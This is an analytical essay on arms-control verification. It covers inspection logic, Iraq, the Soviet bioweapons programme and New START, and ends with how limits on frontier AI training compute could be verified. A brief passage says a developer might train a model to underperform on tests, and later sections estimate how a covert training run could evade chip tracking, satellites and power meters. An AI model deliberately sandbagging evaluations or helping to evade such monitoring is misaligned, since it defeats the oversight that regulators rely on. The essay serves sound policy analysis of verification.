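A state that is 95 percent confident does best with an informal understanding. If its confidence falls to 80 percent, it prefers a lightly monitored agreement. A state that starts at 20 percent prefers to compete, but if its confidence rises to 50 percent, it will accept a heavily monitored treaty even though it still has no good reason to trust its rival.

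Vaynman tests the argument on her Adversarial Agreements Dataset. She compares pairs of states in stable and volatile periods, measuring volatility by changes of leader or cabinet and by demonstrations, riots and strikes. She finds that volatility makes agreements more likely on average. Her case studies include the INF Treaty, the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

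The INF talks are an example of the second route. On 10 September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in Miami to discuss what verification to demand, and they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two governments signed the treaty three months after the Miami meeting.

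The effect of uncertainty about Gorbachev is hard to separate from the effect of the changes he made. He overruled officers who opposed inspection, and a new leader who continued the old policy would have created the same uncertainty without producing a treaty. Vaynman replies that foreign governments can rarely tell at the time what kind of change they are seeing. The Miami meeting supports her on that point, but the treaty still required a Soviet leader willing to agree to it.

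Political upheavals are also far more common than arms control agreements. States have made fewer than one agreement a year since 1713, so most upheavals lead to none. A change of government can end an agreement as well as make one possible. President Trump took the United States out of the Iran deal in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

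### Who decides what is adequate

American governments have usually said that verification is good enough if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time for them to respond. The Nixon administration called this "adequate" verification, and Reagan's officials preferred "effective". Officials applying this standard have to judge which violations would matter, how much warning they need and how likely the other side is to cheat.

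Nancy Gallagher, an American political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that deciding how much verification is enough is a political judgement. She studied the long test-ban negotiations and found that better science did not settle the dispute. People who feared the arms race more than some undetected cheating were satisfied with less verification than people who feared the cheating more. Those who opposed any test ban could always ask for more verification. Broad agreement that verification should be "adequate" helped hold a coalition together but left its members' disagreements unresolved.

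Coe and Vaynman's model implies that such quarrels are hard to settle only because intrusive inspection is dangerous. A 1984 dispute within the US government over chemical weapons fits Gallagher's view better. The Pentagon's civilian leaders wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose what it could not accept. If fear of espionage had been the main motive, the Pentagon would have had good reason to be among the most cautious. Some of its officials may have preferred a proposal that was certain to fail.

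But that tactic works only while the other side refuses. When Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspection, American officials had to decide what they needed to see, and settled for much less than they had demanded. For political reasons, the Americans had demanded more than they needed, but neither country would sign an agreement that put too many of its secrets at risk.

### The charge that treaties bind only the honest

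Sceptics doubt that any standard of verification can solve the problem. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues that the United States follows treaties to the letter, and even gives up programmes that might offend their "spirit", while its adversaries ignore treaties that become inconvenient. Dodge also argues that adversaries use negotiations to restrict the American weapons that trouble them most. In the foreword, Keith Payne adds that officials who have invested in a treaty are reluctant to accuse the other side of breaking it.

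Dodge's evidence includes the growth in the number and lethality of Soviet warheads after 1972. This is a weak example of cheating, because SALT I did not limit warheads and the United States was the first to put several on one missile. It is better evidence that negotiators limited the weapons they could count and left both sides free to compete in other ways.

In the main theoretical reply, Coe and Vaynman argue that sufficient monitoring makes honesty unnecessary because cheating will bring an immediate response. The INF Treaty gives their argument some support. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States while American inspectors watched, which is hard to explain if only the United States felt bound.

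But governments have often detected cheating long before they did anything effective about it. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years before admitting it and agreeing to dismantle the radar. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned, but did not withdraw from the treaty until 2019. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the Americans had relied on their own intelligence to detect the violation.

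These cases support Payne's point about reluctance more than they support the claim that verification fails. Dodge is also right that an open society has more trouble hiding a violation, since its legislature, press or employees may expose it. A democracy therefore has good reason to insist on inspection in a closed country, but not to refuse every treaty. Dodge herself wants a team inside the American government to challenge the government's assumptions before it negotiates again.

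### The end of New START

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. It expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, no treaty then capped the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972.

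The treaty had allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, along with twice-yearly data exchanges and notice of missile launches, as Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports. On a visit to a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host had covered to hide their design. Like the scanner at Votkinsk, the covers let inspectors confirm the one fact they needed.

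Most verification under New START had stopped well before the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending the regular data, and the United States then withheld its own. The treaty's expiry mainly ended the legal limits, any right to restart inspections, and the promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or conceal weapons from them.

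A replacement looked uncertain. Axios reported that negotiators had discussed continuing to observe the limits. But on the day New START expired, President Trump called for a new and "modernized" treaty instead of an extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* records that twelve days later a senior American official said he knew of no interim agreement. In August, Dodge still treated a follow-on treaty as an open question.

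Both countries can still use national technical means, such as satellites, to count silos, bombers and submarines in port, and a 1988 agreement still provides for notice of long-range missile launches. But satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, and both countries could add warheads to their existing missiles much faster than they could build new missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* finds that both appear ready to deploy more weapons.

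Underground testing remains difficult to verify too. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test and muffling its shock waves, a technique called decoupling. They cited a signal from a seismic monitoring station. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event, but it has never entered into force.

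## When no inspection can settle the question

Even if inspectors could visit the site of the suspected Chinese test and found nothing, China might still have set off a small explosion that they missed. Finding nothing is reassuring only if inspectors would probably have found evidence of an explosion had there been one.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is cheating. A sends inspectors who catch a cheating state 60 percent of the time and never accuse an honest one. Out of 100 such cases, B cheats in 20. The inspectors catch 12 of these and miss 8, and they find nothing in the 80 honest cases. B is therefore cheating in 8 of the 88 cases where the search finds nothing, so a clean search lowers A's suspicion to about 9 percent. If the inspectors catch a cheating state only 10 percent of the time, they miss 18 of the 20, and a clean search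 lowers A's suspicion only to 18 in 98, or about 18 percent.

Both results come from Bayes' rule. If A's starting suspicion is p and the search catches a cheat with probability d, A's suspicion after a clean search should be

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Repeating the search helps if each attempt has an independent chance of catching a cheat. Three independent searches that each catch 60 percent of cheats would together miss only 6.4 percent, and three clean results would lower A's suspicion to about 1.6 percent. But suppose the inspectors always catch a cheat who uses a declared site, never catch one who works elsewhere, and 60 percent of cheats use declared sites. The first clean search still lowers A's suspicion to 9 percent, but the second and third don't lower it further.

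Before 1990, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, but missed a weapons programme that cost billions of dollars, according to the Washington Institute.

A's starting suspicion matters too. If it is 80 percent, three clean and independent searches, each with a 60 percent chance of success, still leave it at 20 percent. If A also thinks B hides things so well that each search has only a 10 percent chance of success, three clean searches leave it at 74 percent. A state with a record of deception has both problems, because its rivals start out more suspicious and learn less from finding nothing.

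### What Iraq hid and what it destroyed

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association, Resolution 687 placed the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of sanctions to its disarmament. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), carried out the inspections with the IAEA.

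Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles but tried to hide its nuclear and biological programmes completely. According to a January 2006 CIA review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), the inspections proved more intrusive than Iraq's leaders had expected, and they seem to have panicked, secretly destroying much of what they had not declared and then eliminating the evidence. Because Iraq destroyed the weapons without witnesses or reliable records, it lost its best means of proving that they were gone.

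Iraq kept part of its biological programme. Between 1992 and 1994 it greatly expanded the plant at Al Hakam, which officially made pesticide and animal feed. UNSCOM found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq handed over a large collection of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also admitted hiding missiles in 1991, but said it had destroyed them later that year. Coe and Vaynman credit these discoveries to a chance defection after a family quarrel. That is slightly unfair to UNSCOM, which had already forced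 the July admission, but its inspectors had searched for four years without uncovering the rest.

Kamel also told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed all its forbidden weapons. Investigators later found that this was largely true, but at the time the new admissions mattered more because they proved that Iraq had been lying. UNSCOM responded with more intrusive inspections.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how both further revelations and further denials made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions on Iraq. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates. Two scientists who had worked on uranium enrichment kept documents and equipment, apparently on their own initiative, and until 2003 another official kept samples for growing biological agents. Even if the leaders had wanted to disclose everything, they could not have been sure that they had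 done so.

### Why Saddam kept obstructing the inspectors

Iraq abandoned its biological programme in late 1995 and destroyed Al Hakam under UN supervision in 1996. Yet over the next two years it often blocked or delayed inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing Iraq's weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and an inspector who saw how his guards operated could have helped an assassin. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

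After the war, many investigators preferred another explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have the weapons. He certainly feared Iran, but the pattern of obstruction fits the first explanation better. Almost all the blocked visits were to palaces and security sites, whereas a leader who mainly wanted to create doubt could have turned inspectors away from any factory. Obstruction also seemed to carry little risk. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reports that Saddam expected nothing worse than continued sanctions and limited air strikes, and that he assumed the United States already knew the true state of his weapons.

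Iraq also had little reason to believe that cooperation would be rewarded. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. *Sanctions with Inspectors* compares Iraq's concessions with the threats and assurances it faced. Iraq made concessions in the early 1990s and again in 1995, when it had some reason to believe the assurances. It refused in 1994 and from 1996 to 1998, when the threats were just as credible but the assurances were not. A scholar may rate an assurance as weak only because it failed, but Albright's speech and the 1998 law are independent evidence that the assurance to Iraq was weak.

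How suspicious Iraq's obstruction should have looked depends on how likely an honest government would have been to obstruct inspectors too. Suppose a guilty government would obstruct them 90 percent of the time and an honest one 30 percent. Obstruction then raises the probability of guilt from 20 percent to 43 percent. If an honest government would obstruct them 80 percent of the time, because the visits endangered its ruler, the probability rises only to 22 percent. Some American analysts suggested that Iraq was worried about the regime's security, but senior officials treated its behaviour as a sign of hidden weapons.

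### How the agencies misjudged Iraq

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return for almost four years. American agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman find that these conclusions rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the analysts.

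The CIA's own review describes the same mistake. After years of what analysts called "cheat and retreat", Iraq made clumsy but genuine moves towards openness. Analysts either missed these moves or saw them as further proof that Iraq could conceal its programmes. The review concluded that analysts give a great deal of weight to a government's proven skill at deception. In terms of Bayes' rule, the analysts had raised p and lowered d until a clean search could hardly change their minds.

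Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, under the threat of war, and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding any stockpiles. Their leader, Hans Blix, reported in January 2003 that Iraq's documents left about 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for, which could mean either hidden bombs or bad bookkeeping. The IAEA found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, written from the inspectors' perspective, recalls American officials repeating claims that the inspectors had already disproved.

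The Carnegie Endowment (2004) concluded that the inspectors' assessment just before the war had been quite close to the truth. Charles Duelfer, who later led the American search for the weapons, told the Senate that Iraq's readmission of the inspectors had been a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles (PBS 2004). Letting inspectors in would have been much riskier for a government with large stockpiles.

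The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, an American team, then searched for weapons from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*. The table gives the main conclusions from *Regime Strategic Intent* and the other chapters of the group's report (Iraq Survey Group, 2004).

| Programme | What had happened | What Iraq could still do in 2003 |
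|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Saddam ended it in 1991 | Little; its expertise had steadily decayed |
| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and made no more weapons | Make large amounts of mustard gas within three to six months, and nerve agent within two years if it could import the ingredients |
| Biological | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991–92 and gave up the programme by 1996 | Start an elementary programme within weeks or months |
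| Long-range missiles | Iraq apparently kept no Scud-type missiles after 1991 | Develop new ones; it had designs for ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres |

The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam meant to recover some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan. By 2001 sanctions were losing international support, and Iraq was earning billions of dollars by evading them. A perfect inspection in 2003 would have shown American officials that they were wrong about Iraq's existing weapons, but they would still have had grounds to worry about what it might build later.

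### Could inspectors have proved a negative?

Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, argue that the invasion was a mistake that rational leaders could make. The United States could not be sure of detecting an Iraqi attempt to build a nuclear weapon, and after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 it was much less willing to accept a small risk. American officials demanded incontrovertible evidence that Iraq had disarmed, but the inspections produced only ambiguous results. In their 2014 article, Debs and Monteiro add that inspectors could not prove that Iraq had stopped pursuing these weapons.

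Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the United States should treat even a 1 percent chance of such a threat as a certainty. That standard was demanding. A government that starts with a suspicion of 20 percent would need four clean, independent searches, each with a 60 percent chance of detection, to get below 1 percent. If it starts at 80 percent, it would need seven. If the searches share a blind spot, its suspicion might never fall that low.

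Coe and Vaynman reply that some level of inspection would have settled the question. The United States could have had inspectors watch every possible site in Iraq all the time, at far less cost than the war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group settled the question at modest cost in the middle of an insurgency. In their view, Iraq refused such inspections because they would have endangered Saddam, so the obstacle was the trade-off between transparency and security, not a limit on what inspectors could find.

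The Survey Group is a poor model for inspecting a government that is still in power, because it had captured files and could question imprisoned ministers at length. Even so, it could not document that all of Iraq's biological weapons had been destroyed, and thought that the remains of up to 25 bombs might still be undiscovered. It also could not examine every munition in the country or establish why Iraq had organised its chemical industry the way it did. These gaps were too small to justify a war, so Coe and Vaynman are right that inspectors do not need to prove the absence of weapons beyond all doubt. But their remedy also requires inspections to be permanent. Keiger (2006) compares UNSCOM with the Allied inspectors in Germany after 1919 and finds that both lasted barely seven years, partly because the victors quarrelled.

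The political scientist David Lake, whom Debs and Monteiro criticise, attributes the Iraq War to self-delusion on both sides. Washington ignored signs that Iraq had ended its programmes, and Saddam misjudged how determined Washington was. The inspections of 2002–03 support Lake on the first point. American officials following Bayes' rule would have become at least somewhat less suspicious after hundreds of clean inspections, unless they thought the inspectors had almost no chance of finding anything. Debs and Monteiro explain why some doubt remained, but not why officials expressed so little of it.

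### The Soviet programme that nobody could inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 produced the opposite error. Members may keep dangerous organisms for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, so whether a stock violates the convention depends on its type, quantity and purpose. The convention created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

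Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but some Western scientists found the official story believable, because people do catch anthrax from meat. Nobody from outside could investigate on site until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Researchers who went in 1992 and 1993 found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the plant on a single day.

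Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied any weapons work and kept them away from some of the evidence. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Defectors were important in both countries because a senior scientist knows what a plant is for, while inspectors see only what it looks like on the day they visit. An ordinary inspectorate might have missed the Soviet programme, since Iraq hid the purpose of its Al Hakam plant for four years from inspectors with far greater powers than the Soviet Union would have accepted.

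### Why the verification talks failed

From 1995 to 2001, members of the convention negotiated a protocol to add verification. Under the spring 2001 draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, received a limited number of visits chosen partly at random, and faced an investigation if another member made a serious accusation.

The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, arguing that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and that visits could expose the secrets of American companies and biological defences. Vaynman and Volpe expect these problems with a technology that has many civilian uses that look much like military ones. Six weeks later, journalists revealed that American agencies had secretly assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts, and built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, to find out what an enemy could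 do. The government described the work as defensive, but a foreign inspector might not have agreed.

European supporters of the protocol replied that weak checks were better than none. Both arguments have some merit. A clean result from a visit with a 10 percent chance of catching a cheat is weak evidence of compliance, so it could create false confidence, as the Americans feared. But a programme that faced an independent 10 percent chance of detection every year would have only about a 12 percent chance of staying hidden for twenty years. That might deter a state with only a weak interest in cheating. The risk would not build up this way if the visits always missed the same kind of site.

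The United States was one of several obstacles. Russia wanted definitions and thresholds that others thought would create loopholes, and several developing countries wanted to weaken Western export controls in return for accepting checks. But once the United States withdrew its support, the other members did not continue without it. In 2022, members set up a working group that took up verification again.

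### What states do when they cannot know

A state that cannot find out whether its rival is cheating still has to choose a policy. The table shows the expected cost to A of four policies when A thinks there is a 9 percent chance that B is cheating, as it would after one clean search. The numbers are invented. Keeping a reserve costs 1 and prevents 80 percent of the damage, arming fully costs 4 and prevents 95 percent, and striking first costs 20 and prevents all of it.

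| Damage if B is cheating | Accept the risk | Keep a reserve | Assume the worst and arm | Strike first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 100 | 9 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 19 | 8.5 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 900 | 181 | 49 | 20 |

As the possible damage grows, the best policy changes from accepting the risk to keeping a reserve, then to arming, and finally to attacking. If three clean searches had brought A's suspicion down to 1.6 percent, A would do best to keep a reserve when the damage is 1,000 and to arm when it is 10,000. Better monitoring can therefore keep a state from attacking even without settling the question.

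The United States accepted the risk that rivals would keep biological weapons. President Nixon gave them up in November 1969, before there was any treaty, and three years later his government signed a convention that it could not verify. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack. The Soviet Union then cheated on a huge scale, but the United States did not resume production even after it found out. Such restraint survives a rival's violation as long as the weapon still seems to add little. It is fragile if the technology improves, because a government that accepted the risk when the potential damage was small may not notice that it has become much greater.

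The 1963 test ban shows how a reserve can support restraint. To win over the Senate, President Kennedy promised to keep American weapons laboratories strong and to stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The United States maintained that readiness for decades, and neither country resumed atmospheric testing. Readiness was a suitable safeguard because other countries would have quickly noticed an atmospheric test, and American forces would have had time to respond. A reserve is much less useful against a weapon that could decide a war before anyone could activate the reserve. It can also look like preparation for breakout, as Iraq's did when the government kept its weapons scientists together and raised their pay.

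Americans assumed the worst about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and abandoned restraint. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by about 1962. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so finding few missile sites did not disprove the estimate. By September 1961 satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which calmed the fear of a Soviet lead. But the United States was already committed to a large missile programme, and it eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

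A first strike can make the next threat harder to detect. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into a secret programme that used other methods. The 2003 invasion did remove the danger that Iraq would rearm under Saddam, but 4,486 American troops and 318 from allied countries died by Time's count, along with far more Iraqis. Debs and Monteiro point out that the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme, because North Korean artillery could have done terrible damage to South Korea. The choice of target therefore depended on how destructive a war would be as well as on the evidence of a weapon.

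States can also limit a visible proxy, something that a hidden weapon requires and that inspectors or satellites can measure. SALT II, the Soviet–American treaty of 1979, used flight tests as a proxy for warheads. Once either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, however many it actually held. The United States never ratified the treaty, but both countries largely observed its limits until 1986. The rule worked because each side could watch the other's flight tests, and few generals would rely on a missile with several warheads if they had never tested it that way.

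A proxy limit can fail if it leaves too much useful work legal. The UN let Iraq keep missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so its engineers stayed in practice and its factories stayed open. The limit was still easy to check. The Al Samud II missile exceeded it in 13 of 40 tests, and inspectors had overseen the destruction of about 70 of these missiles by the time the war began. States can also compete in whatever the proxy doesn't limit. The Washington naval treaty capped the size of cruisers at 10,000 tons but not their number, and the major navies soon began building cruisers of almost exactly that size. A limit on the computing power used to train AI would also be a proxy, and its success would depend on how closely computing power tracks what the finished system can do.

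## What a limit on frontier AI would have to measure

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments worry about what these systems can do, but most proposals for restraint would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Engineers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP. Making, shipping, housing and powering the chips that perform these operations all leave evidence.

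### Why the proposals count computation

Inspectors could test each model instead. But a developer might submit a weaker model than the one it uses, or train a model to do badly on the tests, and nobody yet knows how to write tests that find every dangerous ability. In early 2026, AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a verification guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt. Testing also comes late, because the model must already exist.

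Developers need data and algorithms as well as compute, but data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the United Nations' scientific advisers favour compute because frontier developers cannot do without it and large computing sites are easier to monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that governments can deny chips to a buyer and write a limit on computation as a number.

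Some governments have already used such numbers. The European Union places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that these rules relied on figures the developers reported themselves, with no independent way to check them.

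Proposed treaties would forbid training runs above a limit, but they differ on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals, with limits ranging from 10^24 FLOP, in a draft treaty to halt superintelligence, to 10^27 FLOP. A run at the highest limit needs a thousand times as much computing as one at the lowest, so the choice determines whether inspectors are looking for an industrial site or a few racks of machines.

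### Finding the chips

An agreement would probably begin with a registry in which each state declared its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would visit and count a random sample. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could set up such a registry in less than a year. Supply records would help show whether it was complete. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. With so few suppliers, inspectors could follow new chips from the factory.

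Older chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, had matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch had located sites that held only 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

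An inventory of chips shows a rival how much computing power a country has and how quickly it could start a large project, but not what the chips are doing.

A chip could also report its location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity, since anyone who stole it could impersonate the chip from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would protect their keys against the most capable states.

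Satellite images can help find data centres that a state has not declared. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images and missed every smaller one, though the test included only four of those. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips.

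This kind of monitoring is ready now, and it exposes few secrets because it uses what is already visible from outside. But if owners try to hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

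Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Tracking should work for chips that leave the factory after an agreement starts, but it does not help with chips that a state has already hidden. The two governments would therefore still depend on their own intelligence for the initial inventory.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Human inspectors could enter declared data centres as soon as governments let them. They could count chips, install cameras, examine the cables between machines and confirm that some machines are switched off. But they could not tell by looking which calculation a chip was performing. Inspections might also reveal how a company organises its most valuable equipment and which sites work for the armed forces or intelligence services.

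Meters could fill part of this gap. In a 2026 study described in *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, Rahman and Tajdari sorted AI workloads using readings such as temperature, memory use and power draw, without access to the models or their data. Their method was 98.2 percent accurate, but false alarms could still be a problem. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of permitted jobs, a site running 1,000 permitted jobs a day would produce 18 false alarms daily.

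An operator might also disguise its work, which makes such classifiers less accurate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied what inspectors can learn from a trusted power meter when the operator is trying to mislead them. They found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden, because energy use per operation can vary widely. The limit became much tighter when inspectors could also re-run the declared work.

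Inspectors need records to re-run work. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre logs what its chips have done, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. During training, the machines would save occasional snapshots of the unfinished model. Inspectors could repeat the calculation between two snapshots and see whether they got the same result. But snapshots and training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart want the checking done in a data centre that both sides trust, which doesn't exist yet.

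Hardware that attests to its own use might protect those secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report that Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published in 2025, describe a system with three stages:

1. Hardware in the developer's data centre computes a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the programs and data the chips use. Any change to the data would produce a different code, but nobody can work out the data from the code.
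2. The developer later sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the answer.

The codes could come from security features that leading chips already have. Ansari notes that these features did not yet work for calculations spread over many chips, so they could not yet check a whole frontier training run. Chips with tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not hidden something in the design, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

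They are more hopeful about separate devices on the network cables. These could be made with older, simpler methods that both sides could supervise, and focused work might produce them within months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one such device, a gateway that would record all the traffic in and out of a group of chips. The design does not cover computers that a state has not declared.

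Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Ansari is more worried about timing, because he finds that the hardware a treaty needs most is the least developed, and that the chip industry may become less concentrated, and so harder to track, before that hardware is ready. Scher and Thiergart reply that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They are probably right, but relying on access means that the earliest agreements would require the most intrusive inspections.

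### How few chips might be enough

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a realistic average over a long training run is about 4 × 10^14. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. Completing a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time would therefore take about 3,200 chips.

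Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold every year, about 360 chips will be enough after two years; if it falls sixfold, about 90 will. The table shows what this would mean for inspectors. It assumes that each chip and its cooling draw 1 kilowatt, in line with Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, and that the cheat hides the run inside a declared data centre with 10,000 chips.

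| | Today | After two years, threefold fall | After two years, sixfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for 90 days | 3,200 | 360 | 90 |
| Power | 3.2 MW | 0.36 MW | 0.09 MW |
| Share of the data centre's chip time | 32% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Random checks for a 95% chance of catching a false record | 8 | 83 | about 330 |

The last row assumes that each record covers the same amount of chip time and that re-running a false record always exposes it. A few hundred checks could be done, so records could remain useful even after a large fall in computing needs. Satellites look less promising, because a separate building for this run would already use less than the 10 MW above which they are reliable, and after two years it might be no bigger than a container.

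A higher limit would give inspectors more time. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000 chips for 90 days, which would be hard to hide. The number of chips needed for the same capability would fall below 10,000 after a little over three years at the threefold annual rate, or just under two years at the sixfold rate.

Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls differ widely. In 2020 two researchers at OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score at recognising images had halved every 16 months, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language modelling halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months, or a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. Dario Amodei, who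 runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the factor was about four a year.

Based on the range in the 2024 study alone, the number of chips needed after two years could be between about 115 and 980. The studies are based on how well models recognise images or predict text, so their estimates may not be accurate for dangerous abilities. They also cover years when many laboratories were experimenting freely, and a treaty that stopped large experiments might slow the fall in the number of chips needed.

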